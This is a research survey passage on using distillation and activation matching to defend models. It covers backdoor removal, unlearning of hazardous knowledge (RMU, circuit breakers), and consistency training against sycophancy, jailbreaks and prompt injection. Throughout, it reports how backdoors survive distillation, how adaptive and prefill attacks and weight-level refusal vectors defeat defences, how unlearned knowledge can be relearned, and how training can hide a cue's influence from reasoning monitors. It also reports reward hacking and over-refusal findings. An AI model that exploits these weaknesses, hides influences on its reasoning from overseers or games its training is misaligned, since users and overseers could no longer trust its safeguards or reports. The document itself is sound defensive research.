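Neural Attention Distillation never shows the student a trigger, so it can only weaken a backdoor indirectly, by changing features that the trigger also uses. How well this works depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor when the attacker poisoned only a small share of the training images. This is a problem for Neural Attention Distillation too, because its teacher comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

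Distillation can also pass a backdoor from teacher to student. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the researchers uploaded a backdoored CIFAR-100 classifier to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it from another account. They then distilled its features into a smaller student, and the trigger still worked on it. The attack ties the trigger to features in the middle of the network so that the backdoor survives such reuse. In another attack the paper describes, the trigger pushes certain hidden units towards fixed values, which a student can learn through feature matching.

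Chen and colleagues based their defence, RobustKD, on their finding that three backdoored networks had much more variable hidden features than normal ones on 100 random images. RobustKD reduces this variance in the teacher's features before the student learns from them, and uses the correct labels to limit the loss of accuracy. They report that it cut the attack success rate by 85% on average, across two kinds of backdoor and four datasets, and that it still worked against adaptive attacks.

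However, backdoors need not produce high variance, even though these particular ones do. An attacker who knows about the defence can also train the teacher for low variance, so the result depends on how strongly the adaptive attacks were optimised for it.

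## What do activation-matching terms do in defences that suppress harmful knowledge?

The image defences in the previous section mostly used feature matching to make a network ignore changes to its input. Developers of language models also use it to limit side effects when they deliberately change part of what a model can do. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop giving useful answers about weapons but to keep its other abilities. Several defences train it on two collections of text, one harmful and one ordinary, with a two-part loss:

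$$L = L_{\text{push}}(x_{\text{harm}}) + \alpha\,\big\|h_\theta(x_{\text{ord}}) - h_0(x_{\text{ord}})\big\|^2$$

As before, $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are activations at the same hidden layer, $h_\theta$ from the model in training and $h_0$ from a frozen copy. The push term moves activations on harmful text away from their original values. The retain term keeps activations on ordinary text close to the copy's.

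The retain term is self-distillation at a hidden layer, with the frozen copy of the model as teacher. The two models start with the same weights and receive the same text, so the retain term has no effect until the push term has changed the weights.

### Learning without Forgetting

The idea of using a network's earlier self as a teacher comes from image classification. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach an existing network a new task without access to its original training images. They first ran the network on the new task's images and stored its probabilities for the old classes. They then trained it with two losses, one on the new labels and one that kept the old-class probabilities close to the stored ones:

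$$L = H(y_{\text{new}},\, q_{\text{new}}) + \lambda\, H\big(p_{\text{old}}^{(T)},\, q_{\text{old}}^{(T)}\big), \qquad T = 2$$

The second part is ordinary output distillation, so *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) calls the earlier network the teacher and the current one the student. A similar method, Less Forgetting Learning, matched hidden features and froze the old output layer, so it resembles today's retain terms even more closely.

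Li and Hoiem compared these methods on AlexNet, an early image network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy the network lost while learning each of four new tasks.

| New task | No matching | Hidden features matched | Outputs matched | Original images also used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
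| Bird species | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.1 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 0.1 |

Matching worked well when the new images resembled ImageNet and poorly when they were handwritten digits, because the digits were a poor sample of the inputs on which the network's behaviour had to stay the same. The network could learn digits without forgetting ImageNet, since it lost only 0.1 points on ImageNet when it also trained on the original images.

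Li and Hoiem also tried keeping the weights close to their old values. This worked less well than matching outputs, probably because many small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the outputs.

### Steering towards a random vector

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is an unlearning method, meaning that it tries to remove a capability from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave it this loss:

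$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|^2$$

The vector $u$ has length 1 and random positive entries, and it stays fixed during training. The number $c$ sets the length of the target. Both terms average over every token in a text. The texts to forget, $x_f$, were biology papers and security-related documents from GitHub. The texts to retain, $x_r$, came from Wikipedia.

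An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that the benefit came from making the activations larger, so a random direction worked just as well. Later layers process such large vectors poorly. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with RMU had lower top logits on questions about the forgotten subjects. They argue that this loss of confidence leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

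RMU trains only three layers and compares activations at the last of them, so all later layers remain identical to those of the frozen copy. If the retain term is zero on a text, the model therefore gives exactly its original probabilities for that text. The same reasoning applied earlier to a student that shares its teacher's output layer, except that here the two models share all the later layers.

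Li and colleagues tested RMU on WMDP, their set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad academic exam, and MT-Bench, a graded test of conversation. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning.

| Model and method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
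|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 63.7 → 43.8 | 44.0 → 39.3 | 58.1 → 51.2 | 7.33 → 1.43 |

SCRUB applies the same two-part idea to outputs. It raises the model's KL divergence from a frozen copy of itself on the text to forget and lowers it on the text to retain. It removed less harmful knowledge than RMU did and ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. This is only weak evidence that matching features works better than matching outputs, because SCRUB was designed for image classifiers and works poorly when the developer lacks most of the relevant training data.

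A different output method did better than RMU in a small experiment. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried to remove multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model scored 6.8% on the unwanted problems and 62% on the wanted ones. When they instead trained the model to make its output probabilities on unwanted problems more equal, it scored 1.3% on the unwanted problems and 80% on the wanted ones.

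### Turning away from the original activation

Circuit breakers use the frozen copy in both parts of the loss. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on RMU but replaced its random target with a penalty on cosine similarity to the original activation:

$$L = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x_s),\, h_0(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|$$

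Here $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because of the maximum, turning the vectors past a right angle does not lower the loss any further.

For example, let the original activation be $(3, 4)$ and the new one $(4, -3)$. Their dot product is $12 - 12 = 0$, so on harmful text the circuit-breaker term is zero. If the same change happened on ordinary text, a squared-error retain term like RMU's would be $1^2 + 7^2 = 50$. Zou and colleagues don't square the distance, so their retain term would be about 7.07. Training has to find weights that rotate the activations for harmful text and leave the others unchanged.

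A change that improves one push term can worsen the other. The table again starts from $(3, 4)$, and RMU's target is $(8, 6)$, which has length 10.

| New activation | Circuit-breaker push term | RMU push term | Squared-error retain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), no change | 1 | 29 | 0 |
| (6, 8), twice as long | 1 | 8 | 25 |
| (8, 6), RMU's target | 0.96 | 0 | 29 |
| (4, −3), a right angle | 0 | 97 | 50 |

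Doubling the activation's length removes most of the loss from RMU's term but leaves the circuit-breaker term unchanged. The two terms conflict less in real models, because a random vector with thousands of entries is usually much closer to a right angle with the original activation.

During training, the weight $c_s$ falls to half its starting value, while $c_r$ rises from zero to that same level. Zou and colleagues trained small added matrices in layers 0 to 20 of two chat models and compared activations at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU. The harmful text consisted of requests and answers written by another language model. The ordinary text consisted of everyday conversations and a dataset for countering exaggerated refusals.

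They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. The adversarially trained model is an existing defence, included for comparison.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, no attack (%) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
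| Complied, average of all ten tests (%) | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

Average ability hardly changed, but over-refusal rose. The last row covers 500 real requests, of which Llama-3 refused 11 before training and 31 afterwards.

Circuit breakers also worked on a vision-language model. Under PGD attacks on its input images, with a perturbation limit of 32/255, they cut the model's compliance with harmful prompts from 91.0% to 14.3%. Zou and colleagues point out that circuit breakers would not protect an ordinary image classifier, because no class label is harmful in itself.

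### Choosing the layer and the retain data

How well RMU works depends heavily on which layer it targets. Dang and colleagues tried each layer of Zephyr-7B from 3 to 31, with the target's length $c$ fixed at 6.5. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 but largely failed from layer 11 onwards, where the original activations were already longer than 6.5 and training left their length unchanged. Their Adaptive RMU instead sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length, and works at most layers.

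A stronger push also reduces ordinary ability more. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU cut the WMDP biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU in the same set-up. The MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 55.0% with Adaptive RMU and to 56.8% with RMU.

Zou and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they put RMU's push term into their method. On Mistral, RMU's term lowered the average attack success rate to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine term, but the MT-Bench score was also lower, at 7.1 compared with 7.5. On Llama-3, training with RMU's term did not converge. The cosine term is therefore easier to train and preserves ordinary ability better, but it is not always better at blocking harmful answers.

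The choice of retain data also affects both the attack success rate and the model's general ability. Llama-3 already refuses many harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues added examples of refusals to its retain set, which preserves the activations behind those refusals. Without these examples, the attack success rate was 0.6% instead of 2.5%, but the model lost some of its general ability.

Li and colleagues collected ordinary biology and computing texts for RMU's retain data, but found that Wikipedia worked better. If the retain text is too close to the forbidden subject, it can teach the model some of what the push term is removing. More distant text avoids this but protects neighbouring subjects less.

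### What the retain data leaves exposed

The retain term directly constrains activations only on the texts in its dataset, but its effect spreads somewhat further. After RMU, activations on the unused biology and computing texts kept roughly their original size, and the model still answered general biology questions. But it lost the ability to answer questions on introductory virology and computer security, the exam subjects closest to the ones it was meant to forget.

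Li and colleagues found a larger loss when they used RMU to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the two target subjects, international and professional law, fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell even more, from 71.3% to 37.0%. The overall MMLU score fell only from 58.6% to 54.5%, so a developer who checked just the average could have missed the damage. Removing physics or economics did less harm to neighbouring subjects. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points in mathematics and 4.4 in econometrics.

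*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that models trained with RMU and similar methods misbehave when a harmless question contains just one token from the forgotten texts. The paper compares the token to a backdoor trigger that the developer planted by accident. The finding is plausible because RMU's loss pushes the activation at every token of a forgotten document, including words with many harmless uses. The paper proposes adding random noise during training to reduce the problem. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also attributes the problem to pushing activations indiscriminately, and proposes changing only selected features.

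The choice of target vector can have side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness. Two 7-billion-parameter models still unlearned the WMDP subjects and also became more truthful on a separate test. Other vectors could presumably have unwelcome side effects.

### Has the knowledge gone?

The Center for AI Safety, which helped develop RMU, wrote of the earlier version on its page *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model "altogether". The title of a LessWrong analysis, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, contradicts this. Lee and colleagues also describe existing unlearning methods as suppressing capabilities without removing them, since a little further training can bring them back.

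A push term of zero means that activations at one layer have reached their target on the training texts. It does not measure what the weights still encode, and RMU leaves every layer above that one unchanged. Inspecting the changed weights does not help much either, because they are not interpretable, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes.

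Li and colleagues offered two further pieces of evidence that RMU removes the knowledge. First, simple linear classifiers trained to read the answers to WMDP questions from the model's activations did only slightly better than chance. But RMU's loss trains the activations on such subjects towards one constant vector, and no classifier could read an answer from that vector even if the weights still held the knowledge. Second, an automated search for jailbreaks failed on two test prompts after 2,500 steps, although it took under 50 on the original model. Dang and colleagues explain this by showing that the search's gradients shrink towards zero as activations approach the constant vector. Vanishing gradients also made defensive distillation look robust, so the failed search is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

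Zou and colleagues aimed instead to interrupt harmful answers as the model produces them. One of their comparisons shows that a model can have a low attack success rate and still retain harmful knowledge. They left Llama-3's weights, and therefore its knowledge, unchanged and added a small classifier that replaced the answer with a refusal when it detected harm in the model's activations. Across five tests, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers, and both defences refused 6.2% of harmless requests. The classifier's result may be too favourable, however, because the attacks were not designed to evade it.

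Researchers have since found ways around such defences. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) concluded that the original tests may have overestimated circuit breakers' robustness.

RMU is still a standard baseline for new unlearning methods, including those in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) write in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* that circuit breakers have had little testing on models that reason at length before answering. They study activation consistency training, which has no push term and trains a model to respond to a disguised harmful request as it does to the same request stated plainly.

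## Can a language model be made robust by matching its own response to a clean prompt?

A language model may answer a plain question correctly but change its answer to side with a user who mentions a mistaken opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. Jailbreaks exploit a similar weakness, since a model that refuses a plain request may comply when the same request comes inside a role-play. In both cases, the model's own response to the plain prompt can serve as the training target for the altered prompt. One method matches the model's outputs and another matches its hidden features, so they provide the most direct comparison of the two losses when used for defence.

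### Training on the model's own clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the output version, known as BCT. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt $x$, such as a multiple-choice question, and record its answer $y$, including any written reasoning.
2. Make a wrapped prompt $x'$ by adding a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
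3. Fine-tune the model to produce $y$ in response to $x'$.

If $\pi_0$ is the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$$

Minimising the expected value of this loss minimises the KL divergence from $\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)$ to $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')$, as it does with any text sampled from a teacher. BCT is therefore output self-distillation in which the teacher and student receive different prompts. TRADES makes a similar comparison for images. It searches for the most damaging perturbation, whereas BCT uses a fixed set of wrapped prompts.

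Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples, mixed with 10,000 of its own answers to ordinary instructions. Each cue pointed to a random option, which was sometimes the right one, so the model could not succeed just by avoiding whatever the user suggested. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new tasks, this figure fell from 23 to 3 percentage points for the kind of cue used in training. For eight other kinds, it fell from 43 to 27 on average, compared with 38 for a control model trained on its own answers to clean prompts. When the prompt contained a full argument for the wrong answer, the figure fell only from 67 to 59.

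### Matching hidden states instead

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked whether matching hidden activations would work as well. They first tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a clean exam question, recorded its activations at every layer and token, and wrote them over the activations for the wrapped version of the question. The model then generated its answer as usual, and it avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without patching. When they patched only one middle layer, it avoided sycophancy 65% of the time.

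Patching requires the clean prompt, which a deployed model does not have. Activation consistency training, or ACT, trains the model to compute the clean activations from the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{0,t,l}(x)\big)\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $h_0$ comes from the frozen initial model. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the target as a constant during training. Without it, if the target came from the model being trained, training could also lower the loss by moving the clean activations towards the wrapped ones.

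The two prompts have different lengths, so the developer needs a rule for pairing their tokens. Matching every position made training unstable, so Irpan's group used only the longest run of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. If the clean prompt asks which planet is largest and the wrapped one puts "I'm fairly sure it's Mars" before the same question, the shared suffix is the whole question. Its activations still differ because each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it. If the remark comes after the question, the suffix contains only the formatting tokens that end the user's turn.

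ACT is a mixed kind of feature self-distillation, in which both the model and the input differ between teacher and student. It resembles FARE, a method for making image encoders robust, but it doesn't search for a worst-case perturbation.

If ACT's loss were zero, the trained model's activations at the last token of the prompt would equal the frozen model's activations on the clean prompt, so the first token of its answer would have the same probabilities as for the clean prompt. Later tokens would have no such guarantee, because they can also attend directly to the misleading text, which lies outside the suffix. ACT therefore constrains the start of an answer more tightly than the rest, whereas BCT trains every token of the answer.

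### Equal on sycophancy but not on jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. They disguised the harmful requests in ClearHarm with a mix of jailbreaks, some new to the models. Each cell gives the results before training, after ACT and after BCT.

| Model | Sycophancy avoided (%) | Successful ClearHarm jailbreaks (%) |
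|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 64.0 / 61.7 | 54.4 / 16.9 / 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 82.4 / 80.0 | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 73.3 / 74.0 | 88.8 / 72.4 / 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 80.1 / 79.5 | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 86.7 / 89.2 | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 |

The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. But Gemma 2 2B reached only 64% with ACT, compared with 86% with patching, either because training left much of the activation difference in place or because the suffix leaves out tokens that matter.

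BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT. Averaged over ClearHarm and a second test set, the jailbreak success rate on Gemini fell from 57.5% to 5.7% with BCT and to 38.1% with ACT. BCT also caused more unnecessary refusals. Before training, Gemini answered 93.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. On the Gemma models, BCT lowered this rate by less than 5 points. Irpan's group included no harmless examples to counteract over-refusal, and attributed part of Gemini's drop to how they chose between training runs.

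They also trained the models on answers from older models instead of their own. In the sycophancy experiment, training Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its score on the MMLU exam from 90.3% to 66.4%, while training on its own answers left it at 89.1%. The jailbreak results were less clear. Refusals written by an older Gemma model protected Gemma 3 27B better on ClearHarm than its own did, but they also caused more unnecessary refusals.

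### Two different solutions

BCT and ACT both reduce sycophancy, but they appear to change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on each loss and tracked both losses during training. BCT increased the distance between clean and wrapped activations, which ACT is designed to reduce, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss.

The earlier example with two features and an output layer of $(1,1)$ shows how matching outputs can drive features apart. Suppose the clean prompt gives features $(3,1)$ and a logit of 4, and the wrapped prompt gives features $(4,2)$ and a logit of 6. The squared distance between the features is 2. Training could move the wrapped features to $(1,3)$, which restores the logit to 4 but raises the squared distance to 8. A BCT-trained model may still encode the cue and learn to discount it, while ACT may reduce the cue's effect on the tokens that follow.

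*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two more methods that match other internal quantities, one of them the attention weights. Training with ACT or either of these methods also lowered the losses of the other two, while BCT mostly lowered its own. The researchers then measured the average change each method made to the model's activations on 300 sycophancy questions. At a middle layer, the changes made by the three internal methods had cosine similarities of about 0.75 to 0.79 with one another and near zero with BCT's. At a deeper layer, the similarity with BCT was negative. Copying the activation at a single late layer from an ACT-trained model into the original model recovered 78% of the gain on questions that only the trained model had answered correctly. These results come from one small model and one kind of misleading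 cue, so they may not hold for jailbreaks.

If the methods work differently, combining them might help. Irpan's group trained Gemini on both losses at once. Jailbreaks then succeeded 6.6% of the time and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests, about the same as with BCT alone. The group suspects that BCT's gradient was much larger than ACT's, which had a very small weight. Gautam and colleagues also found no gain from combining methods, but they tested only combinations of internal methods, so their result does not show whether BCT and ACT can complement each other.

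### Reasoning models under adaptive attack

Shah and colleagues compared the methods on five models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Their disguised requests were complete rewrites of the plain ones and ended in different words, so the only shared suffix was about six formatting tokens just before the model starts to reason. They added a loss term on harmless prompts, with the same prompt on both sides of the comparison, which works like the retain term in unlearning. They also applied both methods to prompt injection, where the clean prompt had the same task and data but no injected instruction.

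Each defended model had its own attacker, a separate language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks against it. The attacker had 8 attempts at each injection example and 40 at each jailbreak. The table shows the share of examples on which at least one attempt worked, with no defence, with ACT and with BCT.

| Model | Prompt injection (%) | Jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 63.0 / 80.6 | 100 / 14 / 36 |
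| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 / 59.3 / 94.4 | 100 / 0 / 30 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.9 / 49.5 / 42.6 | 97 / 0 / 15.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 / 37.0 / 57.4 | 94 / 1 / 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100 / 96.3 / 98.1 | 88 / 33 / 57 |

ACT was usually the stronger defence, but it had little success against adaptive prompt injection. Even in its best result, on GPT-OSS-20B, more than a third of the examples remained vulnerable. On Gemma-4-E4B both defences failed almost completely, and a second table in the paper lists a 100% attack success rate for both. Phi-4-reasoning resisted injection slightly better with BCT than with ACT, but BCT reduced its accuracy on the ordinary tasks in one benchmark from 69.6% to 6.7%, while ACT reduced it only to 66.8%.

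BCT looked more robust under fixed attacks than under adaptive ones. On Qwen3-8B, no more than 4% of fixed attacks succeeded against it in any of three injection benchmarks, but the trained attacker broke 94.4% of examples. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT on all three benchmarks, with attack success rates of 4.4% for BCT and 29.6% for ACT on one of them, but it did worse than ACT under adaptive attack. The adaptive test was fairly narrow, because the injection attacker only had to make the answer start with one particular word and could not use the defended model's gradients.

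ACT's side effects were also worse than Irpan's group had found. Jailbreak training with ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for BCT. MMLU does not measure unnecessary refusals, so some of ACT's resistance to jailbreaks could come from refusing too often.

### Why the two studies disagree

The models' written reasoning probably explains part of the difference. On a reasoning model, BCT has to train hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, while ACT works before the reasoning begins. To test whether this matters, Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with text from the undefended model that argued for complying. ACT-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time on all five models, but most of the BCT-trained models lost their protection. Refusals by BCT-trained models therefore seem to depend on the preceding reasoning,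 which an attacker can try to disrupt. Gemini's reasoning was turned off, so this weakness could not have shown up there.

ACT did much better in the later study, and reasoning does not explain why. In the earlier study, more than half of ClearHarm's jailbreaks still worked on Gemma 3 27B and Gemini after ACT, but in the later one at most 11.2% of the fixed jailbreaks still worked on any of the five reasoning models. One possible reason is the suffix used for the loss. Irpan's group averaged the loss over every shared token, which could include a long request, whereas Shah's group concentrated it on the few tokens immediately before the response.

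Tuning may also have favoured ACT. Shah and colleagues adjusted ACT's settings for each model and allowed up to 70 passes through the training data, but used a single recipe for BCT. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for every method. The choice of test is unlikely to be the main cause, because ACT also did better than BCT against fixed jailbreaks on three of the five reasoning models. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

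ACT's defence on some of these models is also simple enough that someone with access to the weights could probably turn it off. On Qwen3-8B, Shah's group averaged the change that ACT had made to the suffix activations and found that the resulting vector controlled refusal. Adding a large multiple of it to the undefended model's activations made that model refuse every jailbreak, along with 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting it from the ACT-trained model's activations cut refusals to 1.2%. The effect was just as strong on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other three models.

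### Attacks that do not wrap the prompt

Gautam and colleagues ran a third comparison with a wider range of problems. On sycophancy, ACT cut the effect of a misleading cue to 4% of its original size, averaged over five models, while BCT cut it only to 78%. BCT may have had too little training here, because it didn't make Gemma 3 4B less sycophantic, although Irpan's group had used it to improve the same model by 12 points. On a different sycophancy test, where 50% means no sycophancy, the two methods again scored similarly, with 80% for ACT and 78% for BCT.

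Training with ACT does nothing on prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. The prompt is the same with and without these words, and later tokens don't affect the activations of earlier ones. The clean and attacked activations on the prompt are therefore identical, so ACT's loss is zero from the start. BCT instead compares what the model would write after the attacker's words. On two models, it reduced the extra compliance that prefills caused from 44 percentage points to zero.

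ACT can still protect against prefills without training on them. The ACT-trained models that refused after reading reasoning they had not written had trained only on disguised requests. When Shah and colleagues also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, Qwen3-8B still refused all 82 prompts.

BCT was also better when the misleading material built up gradually. Given 32 harmless biographical facts about a dictator or a fictional villain, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model answered as that person 93% of the time. Gautam's group trained the model with each method, using only facts about Hitler. BCT reduced the rate to 0% for all 44 people tested, while ACT reduced it to 39% for the harmful ones.

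### When the clean answer is wrong

Neither loss contains any information about the right answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer to the clean and wrapped prompts already satisfies BCT's objective, and training can make the model's existing errors more consistent.

Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid this, they kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. This filter works only if the developer can recognise a good answer to the clean prompt, so the method still needs some supervision, though less than writing every answer by hand.

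Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the starting model already misbehaves. They fine-tuned models to misbehave in four ways, including reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and emergent misalignment, which means broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of harmful examples. They then applied several consistency methods, including ACT and BCT. The table shows the average change in each type of misbehaviour over 20 runs, in percentage points.

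| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods greatly reduced reward hacking but made sycophantic models more sycophantic on average, although BCT's increase was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani attribute the contrast with earlier results to how the models behaved before this training. Irpan's group used models that mostly answered clean prompts well, whereas these models often showed the fault even on clean prompts. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to help, since consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama 3.1 models but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

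Training on good clean answers can also generalize badly. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to respond calmly when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. It worked, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure when it should have refused.

### Matching only the behaviour that matters

The clean answer never mentions the misleading cue because the clean prompt did not contain one, so BCT also trains the model not to mention the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where a cue still changed the answer after training. BCT made GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B much less likely to mention the cue in these cases, so anyone monitoring the models' reasoning would be less likely to notice its influence.

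Their alternative matches only how often the model shows a chosen behaviour. Let $p$ be the share of sampled answers that follow the cue on the wrapped prompt, and let $p_0$ be the share that give the same answer on the clean prompt. If $b$ is 1 for an answer that follows the cue and 0 for any other, the reward for an answer to the wrapped prompt is

$$r = -(p - p_0)(b - p)$$

If $p$ is 0.40 and $p_0$ is 0.05, an answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.21 and any other answer gets +0.14. Nothing else in the response affects the reward, so the model can discuss the cue without penalty.

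Imran and colleagues trained models with either rate matching or BCT on one kind of cue and tested them on five others. On Llama, rate matching reduced the effect of the new cues as much as BCT did. It also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, where BCT gave no significant average reduction. It was less effective than BCT on the cue used in training. The models mostly kept mentioning the cues, although GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained one less often. Rate matching used 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but needed 256 sampled answers for each question. The experiments did not include ACT, which could in principle also make models mention cues less often, because it pulls their activations towards those for a prompt with no cue to mention.

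## Does distillation leave unwanted capabilities behind or pass on unwanted traits?

Most of the language-model defences described so far adjust the weights of an existing model, so some of what the training was meant to remove can remain in those weights. A developer can instead distil the model into a new student, which learns only from the teacher's outputs. In some experiments, the student lacked a skill that the teacher still had but no longer showed, while in others it picked up a trait that was not visible in the training data. The student's starting weights explain much of the difference.

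### Copying a model that never learned the skill

Lee and colleagues first trained two language models with 100 million parameters each. They trained the reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other model, which they call the oracle, on only the English. Perfect unlearning of Korean would turn the reference model into something like the oracle, so they trained the reference model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both English and Korean text. They also trained a randomly initialized model to match the same probabilities. The KL divergence from the oracle's outputs fell close to zero for both students.

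They then ran a relearning attack on both students and the oracle, training each for 500 steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at each point, which favours the attacker. The student that started as the reference model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the oracle's speed. Models with 300 million parameters showed the same pattern when the oracle could add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

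Both students had the same targets and almost the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Once the outputs match, an output loss does not push the weights to lose what they encode about Korean. A small change that keeps this knowledge from affecting the outputs is enough to match the targets, and a little fine-tuning can undo that change. Real unlearning methods only approximate the oracle's outputs, so a better output target alone is unlikely to make them robust.

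### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who wanted a real oracle would have to filter all the training data and start again. Lee and colleagues therefore used teachers that had been through ordinary unlearning, by one of three methods:

- GradDiff raises the cross-entropy on the text to forget and lowers it on the text to keep.
- MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the text to forget.
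- RMU pushes hidden activations on that text towards a random vector.

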